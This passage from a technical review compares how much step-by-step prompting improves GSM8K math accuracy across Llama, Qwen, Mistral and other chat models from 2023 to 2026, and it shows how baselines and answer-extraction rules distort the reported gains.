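| 13B base | 1,319 | 5.8 | 22.0 | +16.2 | ±2.6 |
| 70B base | 1,319 | 11.6 | 49.7 | +38.1 | ±3.2 |

Every model gained far more than chance could explain. With steps, the 13-billion-parameter chat model scored 32.6% in Crispino and colleagues' test and 47% on Battle and Gollapudi's first 100 questions. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 54.6% and 63%. Averaging Battle and Gollapudi's two sets of 100 questions, using the chosen message for each model, gives 36% and 54.5%, which is close to Crispino and colleagues' results. This is another sign that scores on the first 100 questions overstated the models' accuracy.

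In the chat rows, the scores without steps are the least reliable. Strangely, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 2.2%, lower than both smaller models, probably because of how answers were scored. Crispino and colleagues let the model write up to 400 tokens in this condition, then took the first number in the reply as its answer. If a chat model began its reply to the earlier theatre problem with "The theatre has 20 rows of 50 seats," its answer would be recorded as 20 and marked wrong, whatever came afterwards. In the step-by-step condition, they avoided this problem by using a second prompt that asked for the answer in its shortest form.

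Their results on easier problems suggest the same thing. On AddSub, a set of addition and subtraction problems for young children, the 70-billion chat model scored 36.2% without steps, behind the 13-billion model's 52.7%. Xu and colleagues told the 70-billion base model to put its final answer in a box, and it scored 80.3% on the same set. The chat model therefore more likely lost marks for the form of its replies than for its arithmetic.

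The 52.4-point gain for Llama-2-70B-chat therefore overstates how much better the model does with written steps than when it has to answer directly. A rough correction uses the average direct scores from Battle and Gollapudi, which are 7.1% for the 13-billion-parameter model and 16.3% for the 70-billion-parameter one. The gains on the 1,000 questions are then about 26 and 38 points. These estimates mix different questions and prompts, but they are probably closer to the truth than 27 and 52.

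### Does the gain grow with size?

Even after that correction, the larger chat model gains about 13 points more than the smaller one. The gap is clearer in the base models, where the larger gains 38.1 points and the smaller 16.2, a difference of 21.9 ± 4 points. So the larger tests show that the gain grows with model size, at least between 13 and 70 billion parameters, though 100 questions were too few to establish this.

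The two smaller chat models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, gained 26.9 and 27.4 points from written steps, a difference well within the margin of error. The first-number rule may have lowered both baselines, but the scores with steps, which do not depend on that rule, are also close (30.0% and 32.6%).

The base and chat rows are not directly comparable, because the two studies used different prompts and scoring. Still, they fit the pattern of LLaMA and Tülu, where instruction training raised the gain at every size. With written steps, the 13-billion chat model scored 10.6 points higher than its base version, and the 70-billion chat model scored 4.9 points higher.

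Xu and colleagues deliberately chose base models. With their comparison prompt, which did not forbid steps, ChatGPT wrote out its working on GSM8K without being asked and scored 77.8%, against 78.8% with "Let's think step by step". They suspected that ChatGPT had seen such problems with worked solutions during its instruction training, which base models have not had. Their Llama 2 baselines of 5.8% and 11.6% suggest that these models mostly did not write useful steps unless asked.

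### Longer instructions and easier problems

Crispino and colleagues tried to improve on "Let's think step by step" by having GPT-4 look up each dataset on the web and write a page of instructions for solving its problems. These instructions helped on many other tasks, but on GSM8K the three Llama 2 chat models scored 26.7%, 32.5% and 54.6% with them, no better than with the original sentence. Vicuna-13B, a chat model fine-tuned from the first LLaMA on shared ChatGPT conversations, improved from 14.7% to 19.8%.

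Xu and colleagues tried a simpler change, printing the question twice. With step-by-step prompting, this raised the 70-billion-parameter base model from 49.7% to 56.7%, but the 13-billion-parameter model only from 22.0% to 22.4%. The larger model's seven-point gain is about the same as the gap between the best and worst system messages for Llama-2-70B-chat, but small compared with the gain from the steps themselves.

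The choice of problems made more difference than any of this. On MultiArith, the open models that Kojima and colleagues tested in 2022 scored below 4% with or without the step-by-step prompt. In Crispino and colleagues' test, Llama-2-7B-chat scored 4.8% without steps and 60.5% with them, and the 70-billion-parameter version went from 5.8% to 88.3%.

Reasoning step by step sometimes lowered accuracy on problems that need only one operation. Xu and colleagues found that it reduced the 13-billion-parameter base model's accuracy from 68.1% to 58.5% on SingleEq, a set of elementary word problems, and from 66.6% to 59.0% on AddSub. The 70-billion-parameter base model improved from 77.2% to 80.5% on SingleEq but fell from 80.3% to 74.2% on AddSub. These models could already answer most such problems directly, so writing out the working could help less and gave them more chances to make mistakes.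 GSM8K problems take at least two steps, so they are among the problems where written working can help most.

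## 2024: Gains by model size across fourteen chat models

The 2023 scores for Llama 2 and Mistral came from separate groups, each with its own questions, prompts and rules for extracting the answer, which makes it hard to separate differences between models from differences between tests. Sprague and colleagues largely avoided this problem in September 2024 by giving fourteen chat models the same test. Eight are open models, from Llama 2 7B to models released in summer 2024, and six are closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Step-by-step prompting raised GSM8K accuracy for all fourteen, by 22.7 to 67.2 points. The biggest gains went to models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, although Wei and colleagues had found in 2022 that step-by-step prompting slightly lowered accuracy at that size.

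### One test for every model

GSM8K was one of 20 datasets in the study, which also included logic puzzles, commonsense quizzes and a version of GSM8K with larger numbers. The main comparison used two zero-shot prompts, one telling the model to answer immediately and the other asking it to reason first. With the open models, the researchers could also begin the reply with "Let's think step by step", which the model then had to continue. The closed models don't allow this, so they got a slightly different prompt. The researchers used greedy decoding.

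The models in the 2024 test did answer directly, so the test avoids the problem that made Crispino and colleagues' direct-answer scores for Llama 2 doubtful. On GSM8K, the direct answers began on average 22 to 37 characters into the reply, depending on the model, which is enough room for a stock phrase such as "The answer is therefore" but not for a worked solution. When the open models wrote steps, their answers began 453 to 834 characters in.

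Sprague and colleagues fitted the answer-extraction rule to each model and dataset, and adjusted the prompts to reduce the number of replies from which it could not extract an answer. They published the share of these failures for every model and dataset, which few studies do, and accepted anything up to 15%. That limit is generous, and in one case a fault that stayed under it probably lowered a model's score by about 10 points.

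### Zero-shot results

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Direct answer (%) | With steps (%) | Gain (points) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7 | 6.9 | 29.6 | +22.7 | 24% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 7 | 10.2 | 59.2 | +49.0 | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 18.5 | 85.4 | +66.9 | 82% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 7 | 20.7 | 87.9 | +67.2 | 85% |
| Phi-3 Small | 7 | 24.9 | 90.0 | +65.1 | 87% |
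| Gemma 2 9B | 9 | 24.9 | 89.2 | +64.3 | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 37.0 | 85.6 | +48.6 | 77% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 72 | 40.1 | 94.6 | +54.5 | 91% |

(Qwen comes from Alibaba, Phi from Microsoft and Gemma from Google.)

With 1,319 questions, the 95% interval for each gain is about ±3 points. Llama 2 7B's score with steps is close to the 30.0% that Crispino and colleagues found in their earlier test. Their direct score was lower, at 3.1% against 6.9% here, as one would expect if their first-number rule discarded correct answers.

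Sprague and colleagues report 66.9 points as the largest gain on GSM8K, for Llama 3.1 8B, but their table shows a gain of 67.2 for Qwen 2 7B, a difference of only about four questions. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, they report 41.6 points as the largest gain, although GPT-4o mini's scores imply 45.3. Both reported figures are for Llama 3.1 models, so they may be the largest among the few models highlighted in the chart.

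The six smallest models have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, but their gains range from 22.7 to 67.2 points, so size can't explain the threefold difference. Llama 2 7B gained 22.7 points, Mistral 7B gained 49.0, and the four newest gained between 64.3 and 67.2, which is too close to rank them. Most of the difference comes from accuracy with steps, which was 55.8 points higher for Llama 3.1 8B than for Llama 2 7B, while direct accuracy was 11.6 points higher.

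In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its report on the newer family, Meta attributes the improvement mainly to better data and more training. The architecture is close to Llama 2's, but the training text grew from 1.8 trillion tokens to about 15 trillion, roughly a quarter of it mathematical or reasoning material. Meta also tried adding the GSM8K training problems to the last stretch of pre-training. This improved an 8-billion-parameter model's GSM8K validation score by 24.0% but made a negligible difference to a 405-billion-parameter model. (Meta left such benchmark problems out of this stage for the released models.) A small model's accuracy on these problems evidently depends a lot on how much maths it was trained on, as the Tülu experiments had suggested in 2023. Meta also changed the instruction training, so the scores don't show how much each change contributed.

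Specialised training can make up for even larger differences in size. In *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint* (2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math, a family trained on mathematical data, scored 85.0% on GSM8K, against 84.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. The 7-billion version scored 95.5%, against 94.9% for Llama 3.1 70B. The models could write up to 4,096 tokens per reply, so these scores are evidence of accuracy with step-by-step reasoning, not of how much that reasoning improved it.

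Sprague and colleagues also collected 1,218 published comparisons from 110 papers, in which step-by-step prompting added an average of 12.3 points on mathematical tasks. The fourteen models gained an average of 52.2 points on GSM8K, which makes it an unusually favourable test by comparison.

### Why the two Llama 3.1 models tie

With step-by-step prompting, Llama 3.1 8B scored 85.4% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 85.6%. Such similar scores are hard to believe, because the larger model got twice as many questions right when answering directly. Meta's own scores, with eight worked examples, are 84.5% and 95.1%, and the two models are also more than 10 points apart in the output-length study.

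Answer extraction is the likely cause. The rule failed to extract an answer from 10.5% of Llama 3.1 70B's step-by-step replies, compared with 0.7% for the 8-billion model and 1.7% or less for the other open models. If those replies counted as wrong, the 70B model could not have scored above 89.5%, however good its reasoning was. Among the replies with an extracted answer, the model was right 95.6% of the time (85.6/89.5).

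When Sprague and colleagues gave the model worked examples, the unreadable share of replies fell to 0.1% and the score rose 10.5 points to 96.1%. That rise equals the share of replies that had been unreadable before. So although the unreadable replies may have been worse than the rest, for example if some broke off before reaching an answer, the true zero-shot score is probably about 95 or 96%. The gain would then be about 58 or 59 points instead of 48.6, and the share of errors removed about 93% instead of 77%.

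*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports a similar fault in widely used scoring software, which significantly underestimates zero-shot step-by-step accuracy on GSM8K. After correcting for it, the study found that worked examples did not improve the reasoning of recent strong models and mainly showed them the expected answer format. The Llama 3.1 70B scores fit this finding very well. Worked examples raised the model's accuracy by 10 points, but nearly all of that gain probably came from how it presented its answers rather than from better maths.

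Smaller disagreements of this kind are common. *GSM8K Evaluation Result*, a discussion on the model-hosting site Hugging Face, was started by a user who got 76.95% for Llama 3.1 8B and could not reproduce Meta's 84.5%. One test in the discussion, with five examples in the prompt, scored the model at 79.7% under a strict rule for extracting answers and 82.3% under a looser one.

The scores for Gemma 2 9B differ by more than that. Meta reports 76.7% with eight worked examples, while Sprague and colleagues report 89.2%. Using Meta's figure would reduce Gemma's gain from 64 points to about 52. The higher score is probably more accurate, because a rule fitted to each model is less likely to miss correct answers. Still, the 12.5-point gap between the two scores is over four times as large as the differences in gain among the four newest small models.

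### Results with worked examples

The few-shot runs covered all eight open models, with eight examples in each prompt.

| Model | Direct answer (%) | With steps (%) | Gain (points) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7.7 | 29.0 | +21.3 | 23% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 12.5 | 56.2 | +43.7 | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.1 | 86.4 | +66.3 | 83% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 21.4 | 87.6 | +66.2 | 84% |
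| Phi-3 Small | 24.5 | 90.4 | +65.9 | 87% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24.9 | 89.2 | +64.3 | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.1 | 96.1 | +57.0 | 94% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 40.6 | 93.2 | +52.6 | 89% |

Apart from Llama 3.1 70B with steps, no score moved by more than 3 points from its zero-shot value. (Gemma 2 9B's two scores are identical to the decimal in both tables. This could be a coincidence or a copying slip. Its answers began at different points in the replies, so the replies themselves were not the same.)

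Worked examples helped far more in 2022, when PaLM 62B scored nearly three times as high with them as with "Let's think step by step". The chat models of 2024 had already learned to write out solutions, so the examples added little.

The examples made the replies shorter. Llama 3.1 8B's answer began 834 characters into the reply without them and 352 characters in with them, while its accuracy changed by one point. Across the open models, the answer began 453 to 834 characters in without examples and 332 to 415 characters in with them. Much of the text these models write without examples is therefore unnecessary for getting the right number, at least on problems this easy.

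### Larger models in the same family

Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2 are the only families in the study with open models in two sizes. In both, the larger model gained less from step-by-step prompting than the smaller one. The table shows how many points each score changed from the smaller model to the larger one.

| Family and prompt | Direct answer | With steps | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, zero-shot | +18.5 | +0.2 | −18.3 |
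| Llama 3.1, few-shot | +19.0 | +9.7 | −9.3 |
| Qwen 2, zero-shot | +19.4 | +6.7 | −12.7 |
| Qwen 2, few-shot | +19.2 | +5.6 | −13.6 |

The first row includes the extraction fault. With the corrected estimate for Llama 3.1 70B, the gain falls by about 8 points instead of 18, in line with the few-shot result. All the other drops are well outside the margin of error of about 4 points for a difference between two gains.

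Going from about 8 billion to about 70 billion parameters added close to 19 points to direct accuracy every time. The small models already got 85% to 88% of the questions right with steps, so even a perfect large model could have added only 12 to 15 points there. A smaller gain was unavoidable. (The direct scores alone can't show whether the larger models are better at calculating without writing anything down or have simply memorised more of the answers.)

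Llama 2 had shown the opposite pattern because its accuracy with steps had plenty of room to rise. In Xu and colleagues' test of the base models, going from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised accuracy by 27.7 points with steps and only 5.8 without, so the gain from steps grew. Larger models therefore gain more from steps than smaller ones when most step-by-step solutions still contain mistakes, and less when nearly all of them are right.

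The closed models extend the pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score of the fourteen without steps, at 62.2%, and reached 96.1% with them, a gain of 33.9 points. GPT-4o went from 58.8% to 95.8%, a gain of 37.0. Only Llama 2 7B gained less than these two, rising from 7% to 30%. Its gain was small because it still got most questions wrong with steps, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was limited because it had only 38% of the questions left to correct.

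The two cases differ in the share of errors removed, which was 24% for Llama 2 7B and 90% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This measure also reverses the comparison within families, with larger models improving more. Step-by-step prompting removed 85% of Qwen 2 7B's errors and 91% of Qwen 2 72B's, leaving about 160 and 71 wrong answers respectively. With worked examples, the shares were 84% and 89%, and Llama 3.1's shares also rose with model size. Llama 3.1's share fell from 82% to 77% when calculated from the uncorrected zero-shot scores, but those scores were affected by the extraction fault.

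The gain in points is useful for deciding whether to pay for longer replies, while the share of errors removed is better for judging how well a model reasons when it writes out steps. Both measures put Llama 2 7B far behind Mistral 7B, and Mistral 7B well behind the four newer small models. They rank those four in different orders, but the gaps are too small to mean much.

### Different ways of asking for steps

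Sprague and colleagues also tested whether their choice of step-by-step prompt affected the results. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on seven datasets with four zero-shot prompts. One was "Let's think step by step", and the other three came from later papers. Of these, one asks for a plan before the solution, and two came from work that used language models to search for better prompts. The scores differed little on average, and no prompt was consistently better than the others.

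This is a big change from 2022, when a difference of a few words in the prompt could change text-davinci-002's score on MultiArith by over 20 points. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on many more worked solutions, so it probably needs less precise instructions to produce one. The evidence is weaker than for the main comparison because it covers only one model, and an average over seven datasets could hide a difference of a few points on one of them. But even an 8-point difference, which Battle and Gollapudi found between system messages for Llama-2-70B-chat, would be small compared with the 66.9 points that Llama 3.1 8B gained from writing out steps.

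## 2024 to 2026: Chat models that write out steps without being asked

Llama 3.1 8B gained 66.9 points from writing out steps when the baseline forced it to answer directly. Few people use a chat model that way, and asking for steps helps much less when the baseline lets the model answer freely. Against that baseline, Llama 3.1 8B gained 14.1 points in one study and 0.5 in another. Most other recent models of about that size changed by between minus one and plus two points.

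### How the baseline changes the gain

Two tests of GPT-4o show that the measured gain from step-by-step prompting depends heavily on the baseline. (GPT-4o is a closed model, but the same thing happens with open ones.) *Chain of Draft* (2025) reports that it scored 53.3% on GSM8K when it replied with a bare answer, about one token long, and 95.4% with steps, a gain of 42.1 points. In *FOR-Prompting* (2025), it scored 92% with a single baseline prompt that put no limit on the reply and 94% with a step-by-step prompt. On the 500 questions used there, the 95% interval for that 2-point gain is about ±3 points, so the gain could be zero. The two scores with steps are close, so nearly all of the difference between the gains comes from the baselines.

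Chat models probably write out steps without being asked because their training included many worked solutions, which makes the first line of a solution the most probable way to open a reply. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), a study of how well models decode simple letter-shift ciphers, attributes Llama 3.1's tendency to write steps under an ordinary prompt to such training.

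A little algebra shows what this does to the gain. Let $s$ be the share of free-form replies in which the model already writes steps before its answer. If those steps are as good as the ones it writes on request, and if the model skips steps equally often on easy and hard problems, then

$$A_{\text{free}} = s\,A_{\text{steps}} + (1-s)\,A_{\text{direct}}$$

and the gain over free-form answers is

$$A_{\text{steps}} - A_{\text{free}} = (1-s)\,(A_{\text{steps}} - A_{\text{direct}}).$$

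Step-by-step prompting gives the full gain in a model that never writes steps unprompted ($s = 0$) and no gain in one that always does ($s = 1$), even if writing steps raises that model's accuracy by 60 points. Both assumptions are rough, but the formula is accurate enough to interpret most of the results that follow.

### Six models, five benchmarks, almost no gain

In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (June 2024), Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff tried to reproduce the benefits that earlier papers claimed for several prompting techniques, including "Let's think step by step". They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and two open models, Llama 3 8B and 70B.

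They did not test the models on GSM8K. The closest of their five benchmarks was NumGLUE, a collection of arithmetic reasoning tasks. The others were CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA, ScienceQA and a set of cognitive reflection tests, which are short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Many benchmark questions are badly written (10.9% of those in CommonsenseQA had punctuation faults that simple code could detect), so the researchers picked 150 sound tasks from each benchmark by hand. They set the temperature to 0 and marked replies with fixed rules, then with GPT-4o where the rules failed, and finally by manual checks.

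In their baseline, they let the models answer freely and asked only that they write the final answer after the "####" marker. They chose this because it made grading easier without restricting how the models reasoned.

With all six models pooled, asking for steps helped most on NumGLUE, where accuracy rose by 2.78 points (p = .18), equivalent to 25 more correct answers out of 900. The average change across all five benchmarks was zero. The largest single change was a fall of 11.33 points for Llama 3 70B on StrategyQA, which is statistically significant (p < .05). But six models and five benchmarks make 30 comparisons, and one or two of them should reach that threshold by chance.

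The NumGLUE result, described as "no significant gain", is still consistent with a gain of 5 points. The 95% interval for the gain, calculated from the published test statistic, runs from about −1 to +7 points. This rules out the gains of 30 points or more that were common in 2022.

Vaugrante and colleagues presented the result as a failure to replicate Kojima and colleagues, who had reported large improvements from the same sentence. But Kojima and colleagues used a baseline that forced a direct answer, whereas Vaugrante and colleagues let the models write as much as they liked before answering. Vaugrante and colleagues suspected that developers had trained the latest models to reason in steps by default, and GPT-4o's results support this. Its replies averaged 531 characters without the request and 931 with it, and accuracy barely changed.

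GPT-3.5 fits this explanation less well. It often gave short answers when it wasn't asked for steps, yet asking for them still produced no significant gain. The choice of benchmarks may explain this. Sprague and colleagues found that written steps help mainly on mathematical and symbolic problems, and most of these benchmarks test something else. So the study is decent evidence that asking for steps had stopped helping much on general questions by mid-2024, but only indirect evidence about grade-school maths.

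### Worked examples and boxed answers

In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues tested whether worked examples still help newer models. They ran instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mainly from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, on the full GSM8K test set. They used Llama 2 7B and the first Qwen 7B to represent an earlier generation.

Every prompt in the study, including those labelled zero-shot, contained instructions to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. The study measures what examples add to these instructions, but it has no baseline without them, so it cannot show whether the instructions themselves help.

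At first the examples seemed to help, but the scoring software took the last number in each reply instead of the boxed one. In one reply the model correctly boxed 6, but the software extracted 12. After Cheng and colleagues changed the script to read the box, zero-shot accuracy rose substantially and overtook accuracy with examples.

They then altered the examples to see which part had raised accuracy. Under the old scoring rule, accuracy fell a little when they replaced each example's question with "xxx", and fell further when they also blanked out the solution but left the closing phrase "So the answer is". When they blanked out that phrase too, accuracy returned to the zero-shot level. The models had apparently been using the examples as a guide to answer format.

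After fixing the scoring, the team looked for examples that improved the reasoning itself. Seven methods of choosing eight examples gave results about equal to zero-shot prompting or worse. Examples with solutions written by stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max, worked better than the traditional ones but rarely beat using no examples. Replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" made little difference in most settings.

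The older and weaker models, Llama 2 7B, Qwen 7B and Llama 3.2 1B, did improve significantly with worked examples, even under the corrected scoring. Size can't explain the difference, because Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B are much smaller than Llama 2 7B and did best without any examples. Cheng and colleagues think that the newer models, unlike the older ones, learned these patterns of reasoning in training.

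*GSM-SEM* (2026), by a second team, reports a similar average. Nine models averaged 89.57% on GSM8K questions with eight worked examples and 89.86% with none.

Llama 3.1 8B got 183 questions wrong without examples and 182 with eight, but only 91 of those questions were the same. The model got another 183 questions right with one prompt and wrong with the other, and these changes nearly cancelled out. Its accuracy was 86.1% without examples and 86.2% with them. Applied to these counts, the paired calculation that Miller recommends gives the difference a 95% interval of about ±2 points. Even on all 1,319 questions, a difference of less than about 2 points between two prompts for this model could therefore be due to chance.

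### The bare problem against "Let's think step by step"

Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test on GSM8K in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*. They tested three models from 2024: the general chat models Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and Mathstral 7B, which Mistral AI tuned for mathematical reasoning. They gave each model either the bare problem or the problem plus a reply that already began "Let's think step by step".

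| Model | Free-form (%) | With the request (%) | Gain (points) | 95% interval (points) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | +14.1 | ±3.3 | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | +2.3 | ±2.3 | 20% |
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | +2.3 | ±2.7 | 14% |

(The intervals treat the two runs as independent.)

Only Llama's gain is clearly above zero. Pushkin and colleagues show what goes wrong when the prompt doesn't ask for steps, using a problem about mixing drinks whose answer is 15 litres of water. Mathstral worked through six numbered steps and got 15. Llama began with "16 liters", reached 15 while explaining its answer, then continued and ended at 16. They chose this problem to highlight the contrast, and they mention that Llama sometimes writes good solutions without being asked for steps.

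When a reply gives the answer before the steps, as Llama's does, the steps come too late to help, so the formula counts the reply as a direct answer. If the model's accuracy is 81.4% with steps and 18.5% when it answers directly (the latter figure is from Sprague and colleagues), it would need to answer first in about 22% of its replies, or (81.4 − 67.3)/(81.4 − 18.5), to produce a free-form score of 67.3%. Nobody has published the actual share.

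Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, ran the same kind of comparison on many more models. They used compressed versions, which store each parameter in roughly 4 bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Their plain prompt ended with "Answer:", and the step-by-step prompt added the usual sentence after that. These are their results for the ten open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters:

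| Model | Plain prompt (%) | With the request (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 87.7 | 87.3 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 86.6 | 87.7 | +1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 86.2 | 85.2 | −1.0 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 77.3 | 78.9 | +1.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 84.9 | 84.4 | −0.5 |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 75.5 | 77.3 | +1.8 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 75.9 | 75.8 | −0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.9 | 80.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84.5 | 84.5 | +0.1 |
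| Mistral 7B | 34.3 | 42.4 | +8.1 |

Nine of the ten changes are small enough to be due to chance, and four of them are negative. For Qwen2.5 7B, the request changed the total by one question.

In 2023, ending a prompt with "Answer:" was one way to force a direct answer, but these models evidently wrote out steps anyway. Gemma 2 9B scored 24.9% when Sprague and colleagues made it answer directly and 84.9% here, and no model of this size has come close to 85% without written working.

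Mistral 7B is the oldest model in the table and the only one that clearly benefited from being asked for steps. Models below the mid-sized range also gained a bit more than the rest. The request added 4.0 points for Granite 3.2 2B and 5.2 for Granite 3.3 2B.

Khan and colleagues mainly studied whether it helps to tell a model that it is an expert mathematician or scientist. For the open models in the table, their best prompt with an assigned role beat the plain step-by-step request by at most 3.5 points. That figure overstates the benefit of assigning a role, because each model's published score with a role is the highest among several roles and wordings, chosen using the test results.

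Some of the absolute scores are suspiciously low. GPT-4o reached 89.1% with steps in this study, against 94% to 96% in three others, and Mistral 7B scored 42.4%, against 59.2% in Sprague and colleagues' test. The compression could have lowered Mistral's score but not GPT-4o's, since GPT-4o runs on OpenAI's own servers. The scoring may therefore have missed some correct answers. If it missed them equally often under both prompts, the gains are still about right.

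The studies disagree most about Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 67.3% in one and 79.9% in the other when given only the problem. One possible reason is how the prompts were formatted. Pushkin and colleagues noticed that Llama and Qwen sometimes carried on the conversation after finishing a solution. Chat models tend to do this when the prompt lacks the special markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, and without them they behave more like base models. This is a guess, since Pushkin and colleagues do not describe how they formatted the prompts. If it is right, the 14.1-point gain comes partly from the set-up, and ordinary users of Llama 3.1 8B would gain less.

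### When worked examples get in the way

Pushkin and colleagues also tried prompts with 1 to 16 worked examples, drawn at random from the GSM8K training set, and averaged each result over ten draws. Mathstral scored 74.2% with the best of these prompts, 9.6 points below its score when given only the problem. Mistral AI reported 77.1%, which the team could not reproduce. So the usual way of testing a new model, with worked examples from the dataset, considerably understated Mathstral's maths ability.

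These examples lower Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy by less than the paper's text suggests. The text gives the model's best score with them as 83.4%, against 88.6% on the bare problem, but the full results include 87.6% with four examples, a drop of one point. Llama 3.1 8B did better with examples, scoring at best 80.3% against 67.3% on the bare problem, and slightly better still with the single sentence, at 81.4%.

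The team explains this as a trade-off between guidance and distraction. Examples show a model that it should write steps, but they also push it to copy their style and layout while it solves the problem. If a model already writes steps, the examples mostly distract it. The results for Qwen give some support to this. With one example and the same extraction method, its score fell from 86.9% to 83.4% when the prompt also told it how to format its answer. The other two models' scores did not fall with that instruction.

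Examples in the model's own style did less harm. The researchers had each model solve the 7,500 training problems and used its correct solutions as examples. When they also asked for steps in these solutions, Llama reached 84.4% with 16 examples, Qwen 91.6% and Mathstral 85.5% at best. Compared with the plain request, that is 3.0 points better for Llama, 0.7 better for Qwen and 0.6 worse for Mathstral, small gains at most for so much work.

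Their most useful result for anyone reading published scores concerns extraction. They marked the same replies in two ways. One was a fixed rule that looked for a number after "####", the layout in the GSM8K training solutions, and the other was a second prompt that asked the model to state its final answer as a number. These are the scores for Qwen2.5 7B without the extra formatting instruction:

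| Worked examples | Fixed rule: accuracy (%) | Fixed rule: replies with no valid answer (%) | Second prompt: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 96.5 | 86.9 |
| 2 | 14.7 | 82.4 | 85.8 |
| 4 | 52.8 | 39.9 | 87.6 |
| 8 | 72.9 | 16.1 | 86.4 |
| 16 | 81.1 | 4.6 | 84.5 |

With one example, the same set of Qwen solutions scores 3.0% by the fixed rule and 86.9% by the second prompt. As the number of examples increases, accuracy rises from 3% to 81% by the fixed rule, but by the second prompt it doesn't improve and falls slightly at the end. The extra examples only made Qwen type "####" more often. Among the replies with a valid answer, between 84% and 88% are correct by the fixed rule at every number of examples (for one example, 3.0/3.5 is 86%), so its mathematical accuracy hardly changed.

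### One model, five scores

Several studies have tested Llama 3.1 8B with a zero-shot request for steps. *Incorporating Token Usage into Prompting Strategy Evaluation* (Sypherd, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), which examines how much accuracy each extra token adds, reports the lowest score.

| Study | How it asked for steps | How it found the answer | Accuracy with steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sypherd and colleagues | Standard zero-shot request | Mostly the rules in a standard scoring program | 75.5 |
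| Khan and colleagues | Sentence after the question, compressed model | A phrase such as "The answer is", otherwise a backward search | 80.4 |
| Pushkin and colleagues | Sentence at the start of the reply | Probably a second prompt | 81.4 |
| Sprague and colleagues | Sentence at the start of the reply | Rule fitted to each model | 85.4 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Instruction to reason and box the answer | Number in the box | 86.1 |

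Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, also got 86.1%, using a zero-shot step-by-step prompt and greedy decoding.

The scores differ by more than 10 points although the studies used the same questions and nominally the same model. Most of the difference probably comes from how the researchers extracted the answers from the replies. Sypherd and colleagues, who reported the lowest score, used a fixed set of rules in which they noticed inaccuracies. The two highest scores in the table come from rules that suited the format of the replies. Sypherd and colleagues' score rose to 83.4% when they added eight worked examples. Cheng and colleagues found no such rise once they had corrected the extraction, so the examples in Sypherd and colleagues' study probably helped the program find the answer and did little for the model's reasoning.

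Besides the difference in extraction, the compressed model may have lost a little accuracy. The 4-point gap between Pushkin's and Sprague's scores, about 53 questions, is harder to explain because both teams used greedy decoding and started the reply with the same sentence. The prompt format, the extraction or the software may have caused it, but the published scores aren't enough to tell which.

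This spread makes it risky to take a baseline from one paper and a step-by-step score from another. Subtracting Khan and colleagues' plain score of 79.9% from the lowest score with steps gives a loss of 4.4 points. Subtracting Pushkin and colleagues' free-form score of 67.3% from the highest gives a gain of 18.8 points. Asking for steps could therefore appear either harmful or very valuable for the same model on the same benchmark, and both results would mostly reflect differences between laboratories.

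Larger models seem less sensitive to this. Zhang and colleagues measured Llama 3.1 70B at 95.6%, which agrees with the corrected estimate of 95% or 96% from Sprague and colleagues' test.

### The request and the steps

Pushkin and colleagues conclude that asking for steps is becoming redundant. They compare "Let's think step by step" to the hand-designed features of early machine learning, which helped until models could learn better ones, and they expect free-form replies to overtake it eventually. The small gains for Qwen2.5, Mathstral and most of Khan and colleagues' models fit this view. So do Sypherd and colleagues' tests, where the request barely changed a Qwen2.5 model's accuracy or reply length. The model, apparently the 32-billion-parameter one, scored 83.4% with about 197 tokens on the bare question and 84.1% with about 199 tokens when asked for steps.

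In Pushkin and colleagues' data, asking for step-by-step reasoning still raised all three models' scores over their free-form replies. Qwen gained only 2.3 points, but that removed a fifth of its errors, and the request takes almost no effort to add. The gain was much larger for Mistral 7B, and perhaps for Llama 3.1 8B.

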